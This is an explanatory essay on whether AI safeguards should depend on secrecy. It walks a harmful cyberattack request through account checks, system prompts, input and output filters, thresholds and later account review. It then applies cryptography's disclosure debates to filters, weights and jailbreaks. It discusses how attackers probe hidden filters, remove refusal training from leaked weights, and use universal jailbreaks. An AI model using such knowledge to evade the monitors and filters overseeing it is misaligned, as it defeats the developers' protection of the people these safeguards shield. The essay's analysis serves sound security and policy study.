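# Should AI safeguards depend on keeping weights, filters and system prompts secret?

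## What AI safeguards consist of and which parts can be kept secret

Companies that build large AI models surround them with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for a cyberattack or for growing a dangerous virus. These safeguards rely partly on secrecy. The developer of a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's own service, keeps the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret. It may also withhold the software that screens users' requests and the instructions that steer the model's answers. Cryptographers are wary of secrets like these because they follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public. AI developers publish some parts of their safeguards and withhold others, and it is not obvious that they should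 treat every part the same way.

In 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish Safety Reasoner, its internal filter. A filter, or classifier, is a separate model or probe that checks requests, answers or a model's internal activity and blocks what it classifies as harmful. If OpenAI published the filter, online forums and small companies could use it and researchers could examine it. But anyone who wanted to get past a filter like it could also run their own copy as often as they liked without being observed.

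In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* announced an open-weight version of the approach, whose weights anyone can download. ROOST, a partner in the release, welcomed the filter's permanence in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, noting that it "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", though a more cautious developer might have hesitated to release it for that reason.

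OpenAI could release this filter and still keep other parts of its safeguards secret. The filter checks text against a written policy supplied by whoever runs it, so releasing it did not require OpenAI to publish the rules it applies to its own users. When OpenAI released the closed model GPT-6 Astra a year later, it guarded that model with a specially trained filter related to the published one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes this filter only as "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard".

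### One harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose someone with a new account asks a closed model to combine several software flaws into a working attack on a hospital network. Developers arrange their safeguards differently. The request's route through them, described below, combines OpenAI's arrangements for Astra with Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5, a closed model from June 2026.

The first checks are on the account sending the request. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity help for people and organisations that have applied for it and verified their identity. If it rates an account as higher risk, it switches the model to a stricter setting that refuses more requests. People using another company's app are harder to tell apart, so OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for such companies, recommends attaching a stable label to each end user. OpenAI can then block one person without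 cutting off the whole app.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's messages and that users normally do not see. It shapes the model's answers but does not inspect or block anything. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the prompt for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, has a new paragraph ruling out guidance on making or distributing illegal drugs. The prompt can also change in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions automatically when a filter detects a possible attempt to produce malware.

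Then an input filter reads the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the filters on Fable 5 check every request along with everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Running a careful filter on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so developers often split the job into stages. On Astra, a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sends only those to a slower reasoning filter. Anthropic has published its own two-stage design, called Constitutional Classifiers++.

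A filter of this kind typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks a request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin". The company sets the cut-off so that the filter also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The hospital request looks far from clearly safe, so the filter blocks it. Anthropic's apps by default pass it to a less capable Claude model, which has its own safeguards, and tell the user about the switch.

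If the sender disguises the request well enough to get past the filter, the main model receives it along with the system prompt and the rest of the conversation. The developer has trained the model to refuse requests like this one. This safeguard is in the same weights as everything else the model can do, so it isn't a separate component. For biology, OpenAI trains refusals separately from its filters so that the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs.

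If the model starts to answer anyway, an output filter can still block the text. Its advantage is that it can check the actual answer instead of predicting it from the question. Some of Astra's filters read activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it writes. When these show a suspicious pattern, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a second check reads the answer, which then either resumes or ends. The slower reasoning filter also checks outputs, classifying each answer by threat type and blocking those that are high-risk.

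The last layer works over days or weeks. OpenAI may send accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors to deeper automated review, and some of them to human reviewers, who can restrict or ban them. Companies that use its GPT-5 model through their own software first get an error and a warning email about flagged requests, and lose access if those requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. Anthropic summarises individual conversations and examines the summaries together for behaviour that seems harmful only in aggregate. This matters in the hospital case because an attacker could split the job into small, harmless-looking pieces and spread them over many sessions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also lists reporting to the police as a possible response in severe cases.

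### What a developer can withhold

Nearly every layer on this route contains something that the developer could publish or keep back.

1. The weights of the main model. OpenAI has released the weights of its gpt-oss models for anyone to use. It encrypts stored copies of Astra and monitors its systems for attempts to take the weights out.
2. The weights of the filters. Besides OpenAI's release there are Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard, both of them public.
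3. The filter's rules and thresholds. Anthropic has published a long list of what its cybersecurity filter for Fable 5 should and should not block, in four categories that run from ransomware at one end to fixing known bugs at the other. The list does not include the numerical cut-offs.
4. System prompts. Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its models. Willison, after questioning Claude about its own instructions, concluded that crucial portions remain unpublished, among them blocks of text that the company adds for particular tools and features.
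5. The general method, such as the idea of a cheap first filter that passes doubtful cases to a better one.
6. Test results and threat analyses. The safeguards chapter of the Astra card is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI left out details that attackers might find useful. It also keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios private, though it has shown them to selected outsiders for comment.
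7. Known flaws, above all inputs that still get past the safeguards. Anthropic's draft scale for rating such inputs includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential can get zero.

A developer can also conceal when a safeguard is operating. Fable 5 launched with a measure that made the model less effective at helping to build frontier AI systems, and Anthropic designed it so that users would not see it working. The model's system card publicly disclosed the measure, and Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* drew attention to the passage, but users could not tell whether the measure had affected a particular answer. Anthropic later changed it into a switch to a weaker model, like the one that follows a blocked cybersecurity request.

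Items 2, 3 and 5 are easy to confuse, because people say "the filter is public" about any of them. A published method lets other people build a filter of the same type, but it doesn't give them this particular filter, whose mistakes depend on its training data and learned weights. Publishing the rules falls between publishing the method and publishing the filter itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the filter's "constitution", the written rules that separate permitted from blocked content, then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the filter on it. A reader of the constitution would know what Anthropic wanted to block, but the filter may block different content, because its decisions depend on its weights and the cut-off. The rules affect gpt-oss-safeguard's decisions more directly, because the filter reads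 them each time it checks a piece of text. Someone who had both the weights and the policy could reproduce its decisions quite closely.

### Levels of access, and what a jailbreak is

An ordinary user of a closed model has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access means being able to read the model's weights. An open-weight model gives everyone white-box access. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training but doesn't include the developer's account checks, filters and logs, so whoever runs the model, rather than the developer, decides whether to replace them.

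A person could have different levels of access to different parts of a system, such as holding a filter's weights but having only black-box access to the model behind it. Developers also grant intermediate levels. OpenAI gave outside testers of Astra what it calls grey-box access, through a special interface that told them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's own testers could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the internal safeguard policies, neither of which customers can see.

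Most of these testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks only get answers that Anthropic blocks as a safety margin and that are probably harmless. Others produce one particular harmful behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. Many people can use a universal jailbreak that one person finds, so it matters in practice whether it stays private.

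### Hiding a defence and withholding a capability

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners with fewer of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records the same arrangement for the next version. A model's capabilities are thus separate from its safeguards, and secrecy can protect either.

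Keeping a filter's weights private makes it harder for attackers to find the filter's gaps. An attacker who obtained the weights would still have to send the hospital request to the developer's service, get past the other layers, and use an account that the developer can close. Keeping the main model's weights private prevents attackers from using the model outside that service. An attacker who obtained those weights could run the model on rented machines, without the filter or an account that the developer could close. The model would still have its refusal training at first, but the attacker could try to remove it by further training, which is one form of tampering.

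Most of the seven items, including system prompts, filter rules and unfixed jailbreaks, belong on the side of defence. The main model's weights belong on both sides, because they contain the capability as well as the refusals that an attacker might want to study. OpenAI's private attack scenarios fit neither side very well. They could help someone plan an attack even without using an AI model, which is a reason to keep them private whether or not safeguards should depend on secrecy.

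Withholding a capability is also less useful once people can get it elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale scores a jailbreak partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would count as serious, on Anthropic's assumption that nothing else could find it. Getting the model to do the same thing today would score zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

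Developers also keep some information secret for ordinary commercial reasons. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic has not disclosed the parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A competitor would want all of these details, but a parameter count would be much less useful to someone planning to attack a hospital.

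Safety and commercial motives are often hard to separate, however. The main model's weights are both dangerous and extremely expensive, so securing them serves both motives. Fable 5's filters also block attempts at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Blocking these attempts protects Anthropic's business, but it also serves safety, because a copy might lack the original's safeguards. The measure that Anthropic first hid from users is also hard to classify. The company's terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic justified the new restriction by citing recent models' ability to speed up their own development.

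## Kerckhoffs's principle and the difference between a key and a design

Cryptographers had to decide what to keep secret long before AI developers did. Their best-known rule comes from *La cryptographie militaire*, a January 1883 article in which the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs criticized French army codes. He listed six requirements for a cipher (a method of scrambling messages) that a whole army could use for years. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the translation that Gantmann and Akhawe reprinted in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*.

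Kerckhoffs objected to secrecy in the physical parts of the system: tables, machines, and above all the code dictionary that the French army then used. He did not object to keeping the key secret, meaning the short word or number that correspondents agree on to set up the cipher. He argued that a secret dictionary was a problem even if nobody suspected clerks of taking bribes. If many officers carried a copy, the army could lose the secret in any battle that one of them fought in. In practice this restricted ciphers to commanders-in-chief, and even they could lose them. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French general Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns.

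Kerckhoffs applied the rule strictly. He thought a rotating metal grille designed by Fleissner, an Austrian colonel, was probably unbreakable, but he rejected it for use in war because it depended on secrecy.

Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that correspondents can remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget this clause, although the second requirement makes little sense without it. If everything except the key may fall into enemy hands, the key has to be something an army can replace. But Kerckhoffs didn't think changing keys could make up for a weak cipher. Some of his contemporaries were content with a cipher that took the enemy three or four hours to break, since orders soon go out of date and the army could switch keys. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as those from a besieged town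 to the army coming to relieve it. Once the enemy had worked out a key, they could also immediately read every other message sent with it. And an army on a long campaign could not count on changing its keys on time.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon made the principle a starting assumption for his mathematics: "the enemy knows the system being used". Real codebreakers often don't know the system, but Shannon's first answer to this objection was that uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker thinks a message is equally likely to use any of 1,000 designs, hiding the choice adds about ten bits of uncertainty, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000. The designer could get the same benefit with almost no extra effort by making the key ten binary digits longer.

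This doesn't cover a completely new design, which would not be on the codebreaker's list. Shannon's second answer was that assuming the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the enemy will eventually find it out. On that assumption, a method with no changeable key gives no protection, since the enemy can run it backwards. A message's protection comes from the number of other keys the sender might have used.

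Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the idea from ciphers to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of "open design" begins, "The design should not be secret." Protection should come from keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole mechanism. They argued that many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering it, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret (page reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*, slides for a university security course).

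People often shorten Kerckhoffs's principle to "no security through obscurity", meaning that nobody should rely on a hidden design as the main protection. The principle requires the key to stay secret. Petitcolas writes in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that everything else "should be considered public knowledge", but a designer can plan for the design to leak and still keep it confidential. The short form is easy to misread as a ban on secrets or an order to publish everything.

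Kerckhoffs also wanted openness, but he argued for it separately. He urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy. He thought officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that gave their keys away. Saltzer and Schroeder's opening sentence is closer to a rule about publication, so it needs more support than the requirement that a system survive a leak.

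### What makes a good key

A modern key is usually a string of binary digits. One with 128 digits has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker with a billion computers, each trying a trillion keys per second, would need about five billion years on average to find the right key. Each extra digit doubles the search time. Security engineers can very rarely calculate the strength of a protection this way, and they have no similar way to calculate how long a secret design will stay secret.

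The calculation assumes that the key is random. If someone derives a 128-bit key from a birthday in the past century, an attacker who guesses this has to try only about 36,500 dates. The calculation also assumes that the cipher has no shortcut. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, but puzzle-solvers break such ciphers with pencil and paper by looking for the most common letters. Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of encrypted English are enough to leave only one sensible solution. The number of keys sets an upper limit on the work an attacker faces. The actual work may be far less, and finding out requires people to try to break the cipher.

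Keys should also be small. Shannon's reason was that the sender has to get the key to the receiver by a route nobody can intercept, and someone may have to memorise it. Small secrets are easier to replace, too.

Suppose a company has sold two million electronic door locks that all use the same cipher, each with its own 128-bit key. If a burglar copies one customer's key, the customer can have the lock generate a new one in a moment, and the other locks are unaffected. Now suppose the locks are safe only as long as nobody knows how the cipher works. A burglar who buys one lock and takes it apart learns the secret that protects all two million. The company then has to invent a new cipher, test it and get it into every lock, which means replacing them all if they can't be updated. Another burglar can then discover the new cipher the same way.

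Replacing a lost key doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, and the owner has to notice the loss first. But losing a key usually does more limited damage than losing a design.

### The argument for open design

None of this yet shows that a company should publish its design. The case for publishing has four premises:

1. Designs leak. Staff change jobs, customers take products apart, and thieves steal documents. The makers of TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use, kept its encryption secret for decades, but in 2023 three researchers presented an account of how it worked and how to break it.
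2. Outside review finds flaws. The people who designed a system tend to test it against the attacks they thought of while designing it.
3. Designers can fix flaws once someone has found them. They may change the design, or they may abandon it before anyone depends on it.
4. Attackers would find most of the flaws anyway. When critics accused the locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs of helping criminals by showing the public how to pick locks in 1851, he answered that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them".

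If designs leak and attackers find the flaws on their own, secrecy only delays attacks. Publishing a design gives up that delay, but it makes the system stronger if outsiders find flaws that the designers can then fix. When both conditions hold, the designer gains much more than they lose by publishing.

The argument for publishing a design fails if certain premises are false. If nobody can fix a flaw, a published account of it mostly helps attackers. If attackers would otherwise have needed ten years to find the flaw, publishing the design may let them find it much sooner. Outside review is also worth nothing if no competent outsider examines the design. These premises come from experience with ciphers and computer systems, and whether they hold for AI is a separate question.

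A case from July 2026 strongly supports the premise about outside review. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message or runs a website, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its designers were an international team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). They had entered HAWK in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, which publishes the candidates so that anyone can attack them. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

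Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, then found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in the relevant mathematics, guided it, mostly with advice on project management. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in a lattice would permit an attack if someone could find it, but had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could feasibly be found. The model found one. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, this reduced the expected work of recovering the secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

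Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its former strength, which removed much of its appeal. Anthropic used coordinated disclosure, which means telling a developer about a flaw privately before making it public. It told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026). No product had to change, because none used HAWK.

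The flaw in HAWK did little harm because it was found before NIST adopted the scheme. An attack that took an hour on a laptop had already broken SIKE, another candidate for NIST's quantum-resistant standards. But two years of public review had missed the symmetry in HAWK, so publishing a design does not mean it has been thoroughly checked. If NIST had adopted HAWK before the discovery, companies would have had to replace working software while attackers read the paper. Anthropic raises this problem and has no settled answer for what researchers should do if a model finds a flaw in a system that people already rely on.

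A hostile government or a well-funded criminal group could also spend $100,000 searching a public specification for flaws. Attackers are therefore more likely to find any that exist, which makes it more urgent for defenders to look first. A published but poorly checked design is also more dangerous than it used to be.

The same project produced a more reassuring result for AES, which NIST adopted as an encryption standard in 2001 and which is among the most closely studied ciphers. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers regularly attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. The model made the best attack of its type on a seven-round version between 200 and 800 times faster. That attack still requires the defender to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which is far too many to be practical, and the full ten-round cipher remains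 unbroken. Because the design is public, anyone can follow how close the attacks are getting, whereas the owner of a secret cipher has to trust whoever tested it.

### Relying on secrecy and adding it

Saltzer and Schroeder admitted in a footnote that some people, especially those used to military security, didn't accept open design. These critics generally agreed that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance, but they still wanted to keep the design secret because doing so could have the extra benefit of "significantly raising the price of penetration, especially the risk of detection".

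Keeping a design secret can make attacks easier to detect. Suppose each attempt to break into a live system has a 1% chance of alerting its owner. An attacker who has read the design might need only five attempts, and would go unnoticed about 95% of the time. If the attacker must first work out the design by trial and error, and this takes 300 attempts, the chance of going unnoticed falls to about 5%. Secrecy doesn't make the mechanism itself stronger, but the extra attempts give a defender who is monitoring the system more chances to notice the attack and respond. The extra work will also deter some attackers who have little skill or patience.

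Governments often keep the ciphers for their classified information secret, but they do not necessarily rely on that secrecy. The American computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalls a former official at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, saying that its computer security centre assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. An agency that designs devices on this assumption can still keep the designs secret without contradicting itself.

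The two policies differ in what the owner would do if the full design were published. An owner who would be annoyed but keep the system running was using secrecy as an extra protection, while one who would have to switch it off was relying on secrecy, whatever the security policy claimed. In practice it can be hard to tell which policy an organisation has, because a team that expects its design to stay hidden has less reason to do the tedious work of making it secure without secrecy.

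Adding secrecy has limits too. It helps defenders detect attackers only when the attackers have to experiment on the defender's own system. A burglar who buys the same model of lock can practise at home without setting off an alarm. A secret design also gets fewer reviewers. The NSA has enough codebreakers to partly make up for this, but a company with a six-person security team does not.

Secrecy also makes a system harder to trust, even when nothing is wrong with it. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations used for digital signatures and other cryptography. Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer, notes that these curves secure much of the web. Each came with a "seed", a string of 160 binary digits. Anyone could run the seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can steer the result, and check that the output gave one of the numbers in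 the equation. The NSA supplied the seeds and did not explain where they came from.

The hash stopped the agency from choosing the number it wanted, but the agency could still have tried many seeds. If it had known of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, about a million attempts would have produced a weak one, and the published seed would have looked like any other. A seed with an obviously innocent origin would have left much less room for doubt. In 2005, the Brainpool designers used such seeds for their curves, deriving them from π and e.

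Cook (2026) writes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that people suspected the curves "not without reason", because the NSA put a backdoor in a different product, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The best explanation anyone had for the curves' seeds was a story that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made them by hashing a joke about himself and a colleague deserving a raise. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, passed on an account that Solinas tried to reconstruct the seeds but had forgotten the phrase. Solinas died in early 2023, and that year Valsorda announced a bounty for recovering it.

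Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock, not to a phrase. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked the result by writing his own version of the program, and dates the clock readings to 1997 and 1998. The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the rest. According to Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, one seed is still unexplained, as are most of the base points, the fixed points on the curves from which calculations start. A sceptic could also say that the agency might have tried many clock times, but some of the times produced several curves in a row, which makes careful selection harder. Anthropic now considers a backdoor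 much less plausible and says that nobody needs to change anything.

Nobody seems to have gained from those decades of silence. The seeds were public all along, so explaining their origin would not have helped an attacker. The NSA may not even have meant to keep the origin secret, as the people involved appear to have forgotten it. Saltzer and Schroeder's sceptical user had no way to check, so a sound set of curves remained under suspicion for 26 years.

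The seeds also show why a key has to be random. They are 160 binary digits long, but two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so an attacker who knew the method would have had about that many starting points to try. This is harmless for a public constant, but as secret keys the seeds would have been about as strong as a random key of 26 binary digits.

### Four questions to ask about a secret

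Every secure system contains secrets, so asking four questions about each secret is more useful than asking whether the system has any.

1. How likely is it to leak? This depends on how many people and devices hold it, and on whether an attacker can work it out by using the system. The French code dictionary did badly here because so many officers would have needed a copy.
2. What does an attacker gain from it? One customer's key opens one door, whereas the design of a badly made lock may open two million.
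3. How fast can the owner replace it? The clock starts when the secret leaks, so the time it takes to notice counts too.
4. What protection remains? After HAWK-256 lost most of its strength, the larger versions were still impractical to attack. An army whose only protection was its dictionary had nothing left once the enemy captured a copy.

A secret can leak often and do little harm if each leak exposes little and the secret is quick to replace. Hotel guests lose key cards every week, but each card opens only one room and the reception desk can cancel it in seconds. The manager should worry more about the master key if it opens every room and changing the locks takes three months, even though the hotel might lose it only once in fifty years.

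## Whether the argument for disclosure carries over from cryptography to AI

The argument for open design relies on the assumptions that designs leak, that outside reviewers find flaws, that designers can fix those flaws, and that attackers would have found most of them anyway. These assumptions are reasonable for a cipher but less obviously true of an AI company's filter, and some are plainly false of other secrets, such as the positions of land mines.

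### Software code and land mines

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, noticed that security experts disagreed about secrecy. Programmers liked to say there is no security through obscurity, while military people stood by the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he tried to work out when each group is right.

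Swire's model ranks a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Open-source programmers expect publishing a program's code to help defenders a lot and attackers only a little, because attackers can find the flaws without it and many volunteers will help to fix them. Publishing a map of a minefield does the reverse, because it shows the enemy how to avoid the mines and outsiders can teach the army little about where to put them. Some disclosures help both sides a lot, and others barely help anyone because the facts are already public. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but called the model "semi-mathematical", since it uses high and low rankings instead of numbers.

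How well secrecy protects a system depends largely on whether attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell each other what they learned. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the argument, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but the next has heard about the pit and steps round it. Attacks on a walled city are rare because attackers die in them, whereas attacking a program that anyone can buy costs almost nothing. If the program's designer put traps on eleven of the twelve ways in, a hacker could ruin eleven copies and succeed with the twelfth.

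In *Security & Obscurity*, a mailing-list exchange with Swire, Aitel (2004) objected that attackers can run any program as many times as they need. Swire replied that they can't always do so when the program runs on someone else's system.

A closed AI model runs on a system that attackers don't control, and every attempt goes through an account that the developer can watch and close. A hidden filter is therefore closer to the covered pit than packaged software is. It still differs from a minefield, because an attacker who fails loses only an account, and anyone who gets through can post the method online.

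Swire made an exception for surveillance. A burglar who walks past a hidden camera doesn't find out that it is there, so the camera still works on later burglars. The same reasoning applies to the layers of an AI safeguard. Each time a filter blocks a request immediately, the sender learns something about the filter, while a review that closes the account a week later reveals much less about what triggered it. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for the details of the review than for those of the filter, even if both are equally easy to hide.

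### When openness helps both sides equally

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson doubted that either side of this debate had a general argument. His paper *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* presents a theorem he proved in 2002 that, under certain ideal conditions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally.

In Anderson's model, hiding a program's code leaves an attacker's chance of finding a bug roughly unchanged, because it also hinders the people who tested the program earlier, so they leave more bugs behind. After *t* hours of testing with full access to the code, the chance that the next test hits a bug is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how well the programmers originally wrote the code. If hiding the code makes bugs λ times harder to find, the attacker's chance falls by a factor of λ. But the earlier testing was worth only *t*/λ hours, which raises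 the chance by the same factor. The two effects cancel, and the chance is again roughly *K*/*t*.

The theorem requires a large number of independent bugs that people find at random and fix immediately. Anderson did not think real systems met these conditions. He wanted to draw attention to how they depart from them, because those departures determine whether openness or secrecy is better in a particular case.

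The owner of a system may test it with access that outsiders lack. Anderson thought this rarely mattered for commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more testing than a few dozen employees. The balance may be different for an AI developer, which can run automated tests on its own filter continuously. Suppose testing totals 100,000 hours and secrecy makes flaws four times harder for outsiders to find (λ = 4). If insiders did 10,000 of those hours, Anderson's formula implies that secrecy cuts an attacker's chance of success per attempt by about 23%. If insiders did 90,000 hours, the cut is about 73%. A developer that does most of its own testing therefore has more reason to keep its filter private.

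This calculation treats an hour of inside testing as equal to an hour of outside testing. But according to Anderson, the vendor's paid testers are often much worse at finding flaws than competitors or research students who want to embarrass the vendor.

Slow repairs also break the symmetry. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Bugs with a common cause break the symmetry too. For example, the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs had existed for about 20 years with hardly any scrutiny from outside the payment industry. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. One could blame either the publication or the earlier lack of scrutiny.

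### GPT-2 and the offence-defence balance

AI researchers had their own debate about disclosure in 2019, over OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) used that debate in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* to show how much both sides had borrowed from computer security.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the full model, which had about 1.5 billion, to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It released the others in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a computer security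 term for coordinated disclosure.

The critics drew on computer security too. Aaron Gokaslan and another master's student at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Gokaslan pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and released its code and later its weights. The team argued that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed one to study.

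By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but not all of them published. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. His decision suggests that norms can slow the spread of a model that several people can build. The Brown students' decision to release their copy shows why this may not last, since a single release makes the model available to everyone.

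OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The lack of strong evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. In a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public.

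Shevlane and Dafoe think that whether the argument for disclosure carries over to AI depends on the properties of the knowledge being released. They ask first whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it or by hearing it from each other. They reject the excuse, which researchers often give, that some other group would have published soon anyway, because every group could use it. They want researchers to ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to make.

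According to the paper, attackers can use published research only if they come across it and understand it, and they may also need money, equipment or skills that it doesn't supply. They may also be able to use defensive knowledge for attacks, as when the design of a detector helps someone avoid detection. Publication most helps attackers who are competent enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in that range depends on what the researchers release. An original idea helps skilled people, working code helps the less skilled, and weights help anyone who can't afford to train a model.

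Defenders need to be able to use the knowledge too, and they gain little from it if they already had it. If the publication is meant as a warning, it is redundant when everyone can already see the danger. Beyond that, its value to defenders depends on how many more people will start working on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. The last two vary enormously between fields:

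| What someone publishes | Is there a good defence? | What does spreading it take? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, within weeks | Often just an automatic update |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Not without giving up master keys | Someone has to change the locks by hand |
| Research that helps people make a new virus | Sometimes; HIV still has no vaccine | Developing a treatment and reaching patients |
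| A method of enriching uranium | Not against a nuclear bomb | Minor protections, such as bunkers, which don't require knowing the method |
| A system that imitates voices | Only in part | Screening calls, or no longer trusting familiar voices |

A computer security researcher published the master-key method in 2003, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He was following his field's custom of publishing flaws, which works well when a fix can reach millions of computers overnight.

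Shevlane and Dafoe put much of AI near the bottom of the table, because AI can exploit the ways people deal with each other. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice, and few would want to. Detection software might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it on calls would mean monitoring ordinary conversations. Big companies such as Facebook would have to build many of the defences, and they were also the defenders most likely to make the relevant discoveries without relying on others to publish them.

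Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude from this that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, so they accept that a publication that harms security on balance could still be worthwhile.

The framework was written mainly for research that gives people a new capability, and safeguards fit it differently. Someone who gets past a filter on a closed model is exploiting software on the developer's computers rather than a social habit, and the developer can replace that software for all users at once. The difficulty of spreading a fix is therefore a strong reason not to publish a voice imitator, but hardly a reason not to publish how a central filter works.

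### The case from computer security's experience

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, think AI developers can learn more from computer security than this suggests. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make its flaws harder to find, and call the idea "in a technical sense correct". But they object that secrecy makes the owners who rely on it overconfident and keeps away researchers who could have warned them.

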